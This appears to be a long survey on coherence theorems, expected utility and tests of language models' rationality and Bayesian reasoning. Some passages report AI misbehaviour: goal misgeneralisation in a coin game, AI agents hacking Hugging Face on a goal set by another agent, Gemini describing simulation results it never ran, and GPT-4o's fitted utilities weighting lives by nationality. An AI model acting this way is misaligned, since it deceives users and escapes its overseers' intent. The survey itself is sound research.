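Alex Turner has shown that if we assign rewards to final situations at random, an agent that cares enough about the distant future will usually do best by keeping more of those situations within reach. For example, suppose turning left leads to one final situation and turning right gives a choice of three. If all four rewards come from the same distribution, the best one will be on the right three times out of four. This result supports the prediction that many agents would seek power, but it depends on rewards being assigned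 at random, which is not how developers choose them.

### A pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. An observer may be able to find a utility function that fits everything a system does, even when the system's actions conflict with the preferences that produced them.

In one of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more to add morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could explain these choices by saying that the assistant likes agreeing with salespeople. But if it actually wants its user to have money and a good gym membership, and weights these aims differently in different comparisons, then the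 assistant or its developers have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

Grace says that under this pressure an agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She expects a corrected system to resemble the old one but waste less. For example, a system that sometimes values a red ball at 10 blue balls and sometimes at 15 is more likely to settle on 12 than to start preferring one elaborate sequence of trades. Because waste hinders almost any goal, she thinks such corrections will usually make systems more goal-directed.

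Other responses to Shah take a similar view. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that advanced AI need not be coherent or goal-directed, but faces some pressure to become so.

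Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, although developers can change a computer program much faster. The argument also assumes that the system has something like preferences. A system with only habits has no conflicting preferences to resolve, though its makers may still want to reduce the waste. Pressure towards coherence is therefore a good reason to expect a system with goals to pursue them more effectively, but a weak reason to expect a system without goals to develop them.

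### Competition and training

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) discusses two other arguments for expecting capable AI systems to maximise utility, neither of which relies on a theorem. The first is that agents who trade in circles end up poorer, so the agents that survive competition may seem to maximise an objective, even if nobody designed them to.

This avoids the triviality objection, because a firm that runs out of money will fail whatever its owners prefer. But competition only harms agents that actually lose resources, and they can survive small losses. It also favours agents that keep their resources, and an agent can do that without complete preferences.

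The second argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which training makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that receives high numerical rewards. If the reward depends on results, a system that goes round in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove that behaviour. This is a more direct reason to expect goal-directed AI than any money pump, because developers choose the reward and can see whether the system gets better at earning it.

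But a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. In one of the experiments Levine cites, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still got through the level well, but its behaviour fitted a different goal. Training is therefore evidence that a system will be effective in situations like those it trained in, but much weaker evidence about which results it will pursue elsewhere.

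### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Even if a system maximises expected utility and we know its utility function, we may be unable to predict its choices in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assuming that the system knows exactly how its decisions affect results in the environment where we observed it. We see its decisions and their results, but not the model of the world it uses to decide.

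In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the patients observed, 40% have good blood pressure. In that group, A works for half and B works for everyone. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The observations do not show how the treatments would work in the other 60% of patients once the drug had changed their blood pressure.

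The AI might believe that A would work for none of those patients and B for two-thirds of them. It might instead believe that A would work for all of them and B for none. Both models fit everything we have seen.

| | Success rate in patients observed | Success rate with the drug, first model | Success rate with the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

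The AI will choose B if it uses the first model and A if it uses the second. Before the observations, B's advantage over A could have been anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. Now it must lie between −40 and +80, so we still can't rule out either choice.

Prediction is easier if the new conditions were already common. If 95% of the patients observed had good blood pressure, B would work for at least 95% of patients taking the drug. A would work for at most 52.5% (half of the 95%, plus all of the other 5%). We could then be sure that the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when observers can rule out a decision, and show that observing the system in several environments can narrow the possibilities further.

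At the other extreme, suppose the system learns that its environment has changed, but neither it nor we know anything about how. Bellot and colleagues prove that its past behaviour then doesn't let us rule out any decision. The same is true if we don't know how the system's actual utility function relates to the results we measured. If the two are closely related, we can again limit what the system might do, but less tightly. We also can't tell from behaviour whether a system believes its decisions are fair in one common sense, because that depends on what it thinks would have happened if the same person had belonged to another group.

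Experiments can reveal more about an agent than passive observation can. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt for agents that choose well under many deliberate changes to their environment. Suppose an agent wants to cure as many patients as possible and knows that treatment B cures 60% of them. Treatment A works only for patients with a certain gene. If an experimenter varies the share of patients with the gene, and the agent switches from B to A when that share passes 75%, the agent must believe that A cures 80% of patients with the gene, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. By repeating such tests, the experimenter can recover the agent's model of everything that affects its utility.

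Richens, Everitt and David Abel published a companion result in 2025 about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals with many steps. Such an agent's choices reveal how it expects the environment to respond to its actions, and testing it on longer chains of goals gives a more accurate estimate of those expectations.

The gene experiment works only because we know what the agent wants. If we don't know the agent's goal or its model of the world, many combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour, just as many combinations of values and errors can fit a person's choices. This is a serious limitation for AI systems, because a system's goal may differ from the reward its developers used.

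### What a safety argument can take from coherence

Coherence supports the claim that if a system consistently cares about results in the world, greater capability will tend to make it waste less in pursuing them. The system will also have a reason to seek resources and continued operation if they would help. To show that a real system meets these conditions, a safety argument needs evidence about how developers trained it, how it behaves and, if possible, how it reasons. For example, when AI agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could read transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to do it. Levine reports that the goal had come from another AI agent and not from any human.

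Incoherence is not evidence of safety either, since an agent could have cyclic preferences about pizza and still be consistent and dangerous in its pursuit of money. Critics who object that a proposed safe design has incomplete preferences would also need to show that the gaps in its preferences would cause real losses, or that training or competition would close them.

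## How language models measure up to the standard

Researchers can measure how coherent present AI systems are, whatever the theorems imply about future ones. Most have studied language models, which write text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word). The results depend heavily on how the researchers ask their questions and on whether the model writes out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers.

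### What counts as one agent

A Dutch book requires the same agent to take every bet. If Ann gives rain a 60% chance and Bob gives dry weather a 50% chance, a bookmaker can charge Ann 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and Bob 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry. The bookmaker is sure to make 10 cents, yet neither Ann nor Bob is incoherent. A language model usually starts each chat without a record of its other chats, so two chats with the same model might be more like two people than like one person who contradicts herself.

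*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats a model's answers in separate chats as the beliefs of one agent, because users of a deployed model also ask questions in separate chats. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests models both across chats and within a single chat. Whether it is better to test across chats or within one depends on who would bear the losses. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question can't lose money to an inconsistency between that chat and another user's. A firm whose trading program opens a thousand chats with one model pays for every bet from the same account, so it can lose money even if each chat is consistent.

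A model's choices also depend on its instructions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told a model to pretend to be afraid, and it almost never gambled. Without that instruction, it gambled whenever the odds were in its favour. One could describe this as one agent with unstable preferences or as two characters with different ones. A fair test of consistency therefore keeps the instructions fixed, and its result applies to the model under those instructions.

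### Consistency and answer keys

Most tests of AI systems compare their answers with an answer key. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, explains why this is difficult for decisions under uncertainty, such as which insurance claims to forward. A key written by experts is expensive and depends on which experts write it. A key based on later outcomes counts a poor decision as correct if it happens to turn out well.

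A consistency test needs neither kind of answer key, because it only checks whether the choices fit together. The two kinds of test can give different results. A model with unusual beliefs or values can reject the experts' choices and still be perfectly consistent, and a model that matches the experts on one decision can contradict itself elsewhere.

Helzner also proposes a graded score instead of a verdict of rational or irrational. The score, α, works like β in the softmax model of human choice. The higher it is, the more reliably the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In simulations with realistic numbers of choices, Helzner could estimate α well but learned little about the agent's probabilities and utilities, because a higher probability combined with a smaller utility can produce the same choices.

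In a small trial, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose among insurance claims and among bets like Ellsberg's. Helzner varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and found a clear effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The score assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event, so it can't show whether a model avoids options with unknown odds.

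### Whether stated probabilities add up

Andrews and Sarkar applied de Finetti's theorem to 15 models, using 365,100 answers. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, in units of their standard deviation. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges. This gave 14 questions per stock and day, each asked in a separate session.

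In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave these probabilities.

| Next day's return | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on each narrow range from the model for a total of 78.33 cents and sell the model a $1 bet on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls in the wide range, he collects $1 on one bet and pays out $1 on another, and otherwise no bet pays. He keeps 3.34 cents either way, which is 0.011 of the $3 staked.

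Andrews proposed this guaranteed profit per dollar as a measure of incoherence. It equals the size of the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where a correction's size is the largest change to any one probability. Here, raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.011 and lowering that of the wide range by 0.011 makes the narrow ranges' combined probability equal the wide range's, at about 0.806.

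The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the Mistral model's answers coherent would typically require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. Rounding answers to four decimal places could account for a profit of at most 0.00005, which is too small to explain even GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence.

Accuracy varied much less. The average squared error ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. This doesn't show that coherence improves accuracy, because a more capable model may be better at both. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would improve their accuracy scores.

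The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are the newest models in any study discussed here, although developers have since released stronger ones. The most coherent of the 15 was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, so newer models are not always more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, and the ranking might change if every model reasoned for longer.

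Questions about several related events produced more incoherence. Among equally long lists of questions about two days' returns, those with tighter logical links between the answers allowed a guaranteed profit about 0.002 higher. Small wording changes also had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change to the question | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Add a count of past returns in each range | Lower |
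| Add a forecasting procedure to follow | Much higher |
| Add the company's name | Higher |
| Add the name and a news headline | Much higher |
| Add that the user had coffee that morning | Higher |
| Add a guess of 70% from a user who admits knowing little | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost none left |

This comes mostly from how GPT-OSS-120B answers different questions about the same day. Random variation between answers explains little of it. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging repeated answers helped only modestly.

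### Consistency within a chat

Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast between asking questions separately and together. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future political, economic and cultural events, using ten scenarios to test each of three rules. The rules were that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, that an event should not get a higher probability than another event it guarantees, and that the probabilities of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 1. In separate chats, the answers broke the rule more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one.

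The models can therefore apply the basic laws of probability when their earlier answers are in the chat. But consistency within a chat may show little more than that a model fits its new answers to its earlier ones. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and then gives dry weather 40%. In another chat, asked about dry weather first, it gives both 50%. Each chat is coherent, but the model has no settled opinion about rain, and its answers depended on the order of the questions.

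### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues tested updating in worlds of fictional proteins, so that a model could not have learned the answers in training. The model receives a prior probability for each protein, the statistical distribution of every measurement, and the results of some experiments. It has to work out the posterior.

In one example with four equally likely proteins, an experiment gives a reading of −1.47. Readings average −0.78 for Xylocorein and 0.94 for Nebulase. Given how widely each protein's readings vary, this reading is about 29 times as likely if the protein is Xylocorein as if it is Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B gave these probabilities.

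| Protein | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 64.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 35.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Either of the other two | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without reasoning, the model picked the right protein and ruled out the right alternatives, but it treated the evidence as favouring Xylocorein by less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out the formula for each protein, calculated the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule exactly. This pattern held across the simpler worlds. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by the length limit, and the models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a result that was already right.

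Without reasoning, the models' errors left all five tested with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein than an exact Bayesian agent when they also chose which experiment to run next. The gap was just as large in a version of Twenty Questions about animals. There, the researchers had no outside source of likelihoods, so they checked each model's posterior against its own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma's posterior stayed mostly consistent with those judgements for up to ten questions.

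In harder worlds, no formula gives the likelihoods, so one has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the following answers in one such case.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

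Using reasoning alone, Gemini recognised that it needed a simulation, then described running one and reported results, although it could not run anything. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced uncertain quantities with their averages and gave two of the four proteins a probability of zero. This mistake is especially serious because conditioning on later evidence can never raise a probability of zero. With access to code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation, and its remaining error was about as large as expected from a finite number of samples.

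These are strong results for models that can reason and run code, but the researchers supplied the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods. In the clinic example, this is like giving the doctor the 1%, 90% and 9% figures and checking the calculation. A model that calculates perfectly could still start from a poor prior or fail to consider the true disease.

### Rankings of outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models have more consistent preferences. The researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter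 of such sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Other signs of expected utility maximisation grew stronger with scale. The value a larger model gave to a lottery was closer to the average of the values it gave to the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the possible winners of an election. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60% of the time.

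Greater coherence did not bring better values. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The larger models also tended to discount future money hyperbolically, as people do, which can lead an agent to abandon its earlier plans. For example, an agent that divides the value of a sum t months away by 1 + 0.2t prefers $110 in 13 months to $100 in 12 months. A year later, it prefers $100 immediately to $110 in a month.

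### The axioms with and without reasoning

Tak and colleagues directly tested whether language models obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models from several families did so more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B came close to maximising expected money. It took a gamble almost exactly when the average prize exceeded the sure amount, gave stated probabilities nearly their proper weight and showed little loss aversion. Prospect theory would therefore describe it poorly. Expected utility theory permits such choices but doesn't require them, and they could be bad advice for a user who can't afford to lose the money.

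The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to one with unknown odds. On its own, this preference could reflect a belief that the unknown odds are unfavourable. The model would violate the sure-thing principle if it kept choosing the known odds after the experimenter changed which colour wins.

Some answers also raise doubts about what these tests measure. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the related model Qwen3-8B reasoned that an AI can't receive money and said it was indifferent. This could be a sensible reading of an odd question, but a test of the axioms would count it as a failure to prefer more money to less.

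### Position and irrelevant options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each model had to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. It had to answer with a single letter, so the researchers could work with the probability of each letter, which they could read directly from the open models. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

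| Model | Treats identical options alike | Prefers higher return with lower risk | Transitivity | Ignores an inferior third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

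Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and most had very few preference cycles. But when both options were the same investment, GPT-4o gave one of the two answer letters more than 99% of the probability. Although harmless there, this bias can decide the choice between two nearly equal options. The researchers removed its effect from the other scores by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging.

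The last column concerns the effect of adding a third investment that is worse than both of the others. This should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 0.3 means those odds changed by a factor of almost six. This requirement is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. A model can violate it and still rank the original two investments in the same order.

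All 12 models were averse to risk, but to very different degrees. Given a choice between an investment with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15% and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%, Ministral 3 would choose the safer one and Qwen 3 8B the riskier one, according to the utility functions that Buchanan and Foster fitted. Both choices are rational, and a user who let a model decide without specifying how much risk to take would get that model's attitude to risk.

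These results look better than Tak and colleagues' finding that models without reasoning often violate the axioms, but the tasks differ. Comparing two investments on two numbers is simpler than their mixed set of tests, and averaging over both orders removes one source of inconsistency.

### Moral choices and the danger of averaging

Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. Each model completed the full set of comparisons 12 times, once for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders.

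The researchers applied three tests to each set, since a model that picks A over B 60% of the time need not be irrational.

| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ranking | One ranking agrees with the more probable answer in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| Firm ranking | One ranking agrees with answers given at least 90% probability in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | The probabilities could come from choosing at random among several rankings | 13 of 60 |

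A model can pass the weak test and fail the mixture test. Suppose it always picks A over B and B over C but picks A over C only half the time. No mixture of rankings fits these choices, because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

A pass rate of 60% on the weak test is much better than chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and random answers would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets. The result also conflicts less with Mazeika and colleagues' figure than it seems to. Seven options form 35 groups of three, so if 1% of groups contain a cycle, as many as 35% of the sets could contain at least one.

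Sensitivity to the order of presentation is harder to excuse. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two wrongs in each pair changed the model's ranking or where it failed to have one. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care went from worst to second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and mixture tests, and their rankings were nearly the same. Yet none of Gemini's individual sets had passed the mixture test. The table shows how this can happen with a simple example, giving the probability that a model judges one wrong worse than another.

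| Comparison | First order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the model's more probable answers make A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the reverse order, they form the opposite cycle. The average ranks A worst, then B, then C, although the model's answers don't fit this ranking in either order.

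Averaging is reasonable when it removes a bias unrelated to the options, as in the investment study. But it can also create an artificial ranking, so researchers need to check whether the averaged ranking predicts the model's separate answers.

### Preferences that do not act as incentives

Even a ranking that predicts a model's choices well may be little help in predicting its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved among different nationalities, religions or animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

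The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of prompts, one promised an outcome the model had ranked highly and the other an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each had been promised.

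| Entry | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because telling them directly to try harder improved it. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful. One possible explanation is that training against helping with harmful projects affects how models write, while the rankings they give in forced choices have no effect on their writing.

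An expected utility maximiser would have a reason to write better if doing so made an outcome it preferred more likely. A model might doubt that the sponsor exists, or treat the promise as part of an exercise, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model has no preferences. But on a functionalist view, which identifies utilities partly by their role in action, a ranking that affects only answers to forced choices is a weak candidate for a utility function. Showing that a model will pursue the outcomes it ranks highest requires evidence from other kinds of behaviour.

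### How much incoherence costs

Any user of a language model might change its forecast by making an irrelevant remark. For example, a user who mentions coffee may get a different answer from one who doesn't. Many more users could encounter this problem than will ever face a bookmaker.

The best evidence on whether incoherence harms decisions comes from predictive models other than language models. Reason and colleagues had a simplified Bayesian model choose 100 pieces of data to learn from, using different formulas that would agree if the model were coherent. With one formula, the model learned less than it would have from random data, entirely because of how that formula relied on coherence. With another, it did almost as well as an exact Bayesian model.

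Across eight other approximate models, the two formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions. Two of these models were about equally incoherent, but the less accurate one lost nearly nine times as much per disagreement. In a separate comparison, a neural network called TabPFN was the most accurate method on seven of eight data sets, yet on the classification data sets it was at least ten times as incoherent as a less accurate method. The close link between coherence and accuracy that Andrews and Sarkar found among language models therefore doesn't hold for predictors in general.

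Incoherence is most likely to matter when a program combines several of a model's answers, or chooses an action by predicting how the model's beliefs will change. Developers of such programs should test for it. For someone who needs a single forecast, accuracy matters more than coherence.

### Whether a language model could be ideally rational

According to a summary by Filbry and colleagues, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that language models can never be ideally rational because they state probabilities by sampling words. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "50%" or "60%" when asked about rain, and equally likely to answer "40%" or "50%" when asked about dry weather. If separate chats draw these answers independently, the two probabilities add up to 1 only half the time. Making the model always give its most probable answer removes the randomness, but predicting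 words doesn't guarantee that the most probable answers to different questions will be consistent with each other. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, for example, are nearly constant but incoherent.

This is a good reason not to treat a model's answers as the beliefs of an ideal agent. It is a weaker objection to language models in particular, because no machine with limited computation can be ideally rational. It also applies to answers the model samples separately, but a model can be part of a larger system that stores one set of probabilities, updates it with code and takes every answer from it. That system's answers can be coherent even though a language model writes them out.

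## Building Bayesian decision-making into AI systems

Developers can make an AI system more coherent by adding a separate program that stores its probabilities and makes its choices. They can also train a language model to behave more like a Bayesian, or give a system an objective that accounts for uncertainty about what people want.

### A controller that holds the probabilities

Many AI products are now agentic systems, in which language models call tools and one another to complete a task. In *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose using a controller that follows the expected utility rule to decide what to call next and when to stop, without changing the models themselves. The controller keeps probabilities about the task and treats each model's output as evidence. It gathers more evidence only when the expected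 improvement exceeds the cost.

Suppose a model has written some code that has an 80% chance of passing a full set of tests. Shipping the code is worth 10 if it would pass and −30 if it would fail, and withholding it is worth 0. Shipping at once has an expected utility of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Running the tests reduces utility by 1 and removes the uncertainty about the code. The controller can then ship the code only if it passes, which has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so it should run the tests. Like Pauker and Kassirer's rule for doctors, the controller's rule has two cut-offs. It should withhold the code if the chance of passing is below 10%, ship it untested if the chance is above about 97%, and test it in between.

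Most evidence is less conclusive. Suppose a second model reviews code and approves 90% of the code that would pass and 30% of the code that would fail. Its approval raises the odds that the code will pass from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of 92%, so the controller should still run the tests. The reviewer doesn't have to be Bayesian, but the controller needs an estimate of how often the reviewer is right. Papamarkou and colleagues would base this estimate on past tasks with known outcomes. They would treat a model's stated confidence as evidence of the same kind, because models often overestimate their chances of success.

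The controller can make the wrong decision if it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose it asks the reviewer again and gets a second approval. If it treats the two reviews as independent, the odds rise to 36:1, a probability of 97.3%, and it ships the code untested. But the reviewer may just have repeated its first judgement. The probability would then still be 92%, and skipping the tests would lower the expected utility from 8.2 to 6.9.

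One remedy is to weaken each piece of evidence by raising its likelihood ratio to a power α:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α.

If α is 1/2, two approvals multiply the odds by √3 × √3 = 3, as much as one approval did before. This is correct if the second review adds nothing, but too cautious if the reviews are independent. The controller also has to learn α from past outcomes, and its estimates may become wrong when the tasks or models change. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that the controller decline to act or ask a person when the evidence is fragile.

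The calculations also take time. Valuing a call exactly would require the controller to evaluate every series of calls that might follow it. Looking only one step ahead takes much less computation but, as with Pathfinder, can miss observations that are useful only together.

It is unclear whether most systems need such a controller. Developers usually direct agents with prompts and fixed workflows, and many reinforcement learning systems choose well without storing explicit probabilities. Language models that can reason and run code apply Bayes' rule correctly in some tests without outside help. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that the lack of an explicit Bayesian layer limits current systems. They expect a controller to help most in long tasks with high stakes and many tools, but they offer design patterns without testing a complete system. A more modest advantage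 is that a controller's assumptions are easy to inspect. A developer who thinks −30 understates the harm of shipping faulty code can find that number and change it.

### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

A controller needs a list of hypotheses, which is hard to write for a task like online shopping. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to imitate a Bayesian program on a simple task, then tested them on harder ones.

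In the simple task, the model recommended flights over five rounds. In each round, it saw three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one and then learned which one the user preferred. Each simulated user gave a fixed weight to each feature and always chose the flight with the highest total score. There were only 624 possible sets of weights, so a program could apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program began by giving every set equal probability and, after each round, ruled out those that did not fit the user's choice.

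A Bayesian program picked the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 37% both times, and guessing would score 33%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

Qiu and colleagues then trained copies of three models on example conversations. In some examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred. In others, it recommended the Bayesian program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

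| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training the model on the program's guesses works better than training it on correct answers. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the model can't yet infer, so there is no rule for it to learn. The program's guess depends only on what the model has already seen.

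The training also helped with other tasks. Without further training, the Bayesian-taught Gemma recommended the right hotel 66% of the time, compared with 53% for the copy trained on correct answers. In a simulated web shop with real products, the figures were 73% and 61%.

Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to act as users. The participants' choices did not always match the preferences they had stated, and the Bayesian-taught models predicted those choices better than the Bayesian program did. The program wrongly assumed that people always choose what they prefer. A model that approximates Bayesian reasoning can therefore predict better than an exact Bayesian program that starts from a false assumption. Qiu and colleagues trained only small models and leave open whether the method would help larger models or models trained to reason at length.

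A model whose choices look Bayesian may not be using Bayesian reasoning internally. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) by examining the internal activity of the trained Gemma models. They could extract approximate probabilities for the user's preferences from this activity. They then altered it to represent a different belief, such as that the user wants a low price, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77% on this test. The copy trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance, so it seems to make little use of its beliefs.

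In another test, they applied the expected utility formula to the beliefs they had read from each model to calculate the best flight. This raised agreement with the exact program from 84% to only 86% for the Bayesian-taught model, and from 69% to 78% for the other copy. The Bayesian-taught model was therefore choosing about as well as its beliefs allowed, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian-taught model is still not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

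Results from Qiu and colleagues also offer some support for using a controller. They found that asking a model to state its beliefs and having a separate program choose the flight generally worked better than asking the model for a recommendation.

### Penalties for incoherence

In Bayesian teaching, a model learns to imitate a program that can already do a version of the task. Andrews proposes a training signal that needs neither such a program nor correct answers. A developer generates artificial problems, collects the model's responses, and calculates how far they are from being consistent with any set of probabilities or utilities. Training can then reduce this distance along with the model's other errors.

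| The model's task | Theorem | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Give probabilities for related events | De Finetti's | A bookmaker's guaranteed profit per dollar staked |
| Choose purchases at various prices | Afriat's | The share by which budgets must shrink to remove the contradiction |
| Divide money among assets that pay out in different states | Echenique and Saito's | How far apart two payoffs must be before the test compares them, if ignoring closer pairs is to remove the contradiction |

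The shopper whose budgets had to shrink by a third would receive a penalty of 1/3. Because the theorems hold in both directions, responses with no penalty pass any test of the same kind of rationality. For purchases, this holds only if the prices are drawn at random, because a contradiction can go undetected when baskets cost exactly the same.

The asset penalty would discourage the caution about unknown odds that most people show in the Ellsberg problem. A developer who considers that caution reasonable could instead use a test based on a weaker theory that allows it, such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

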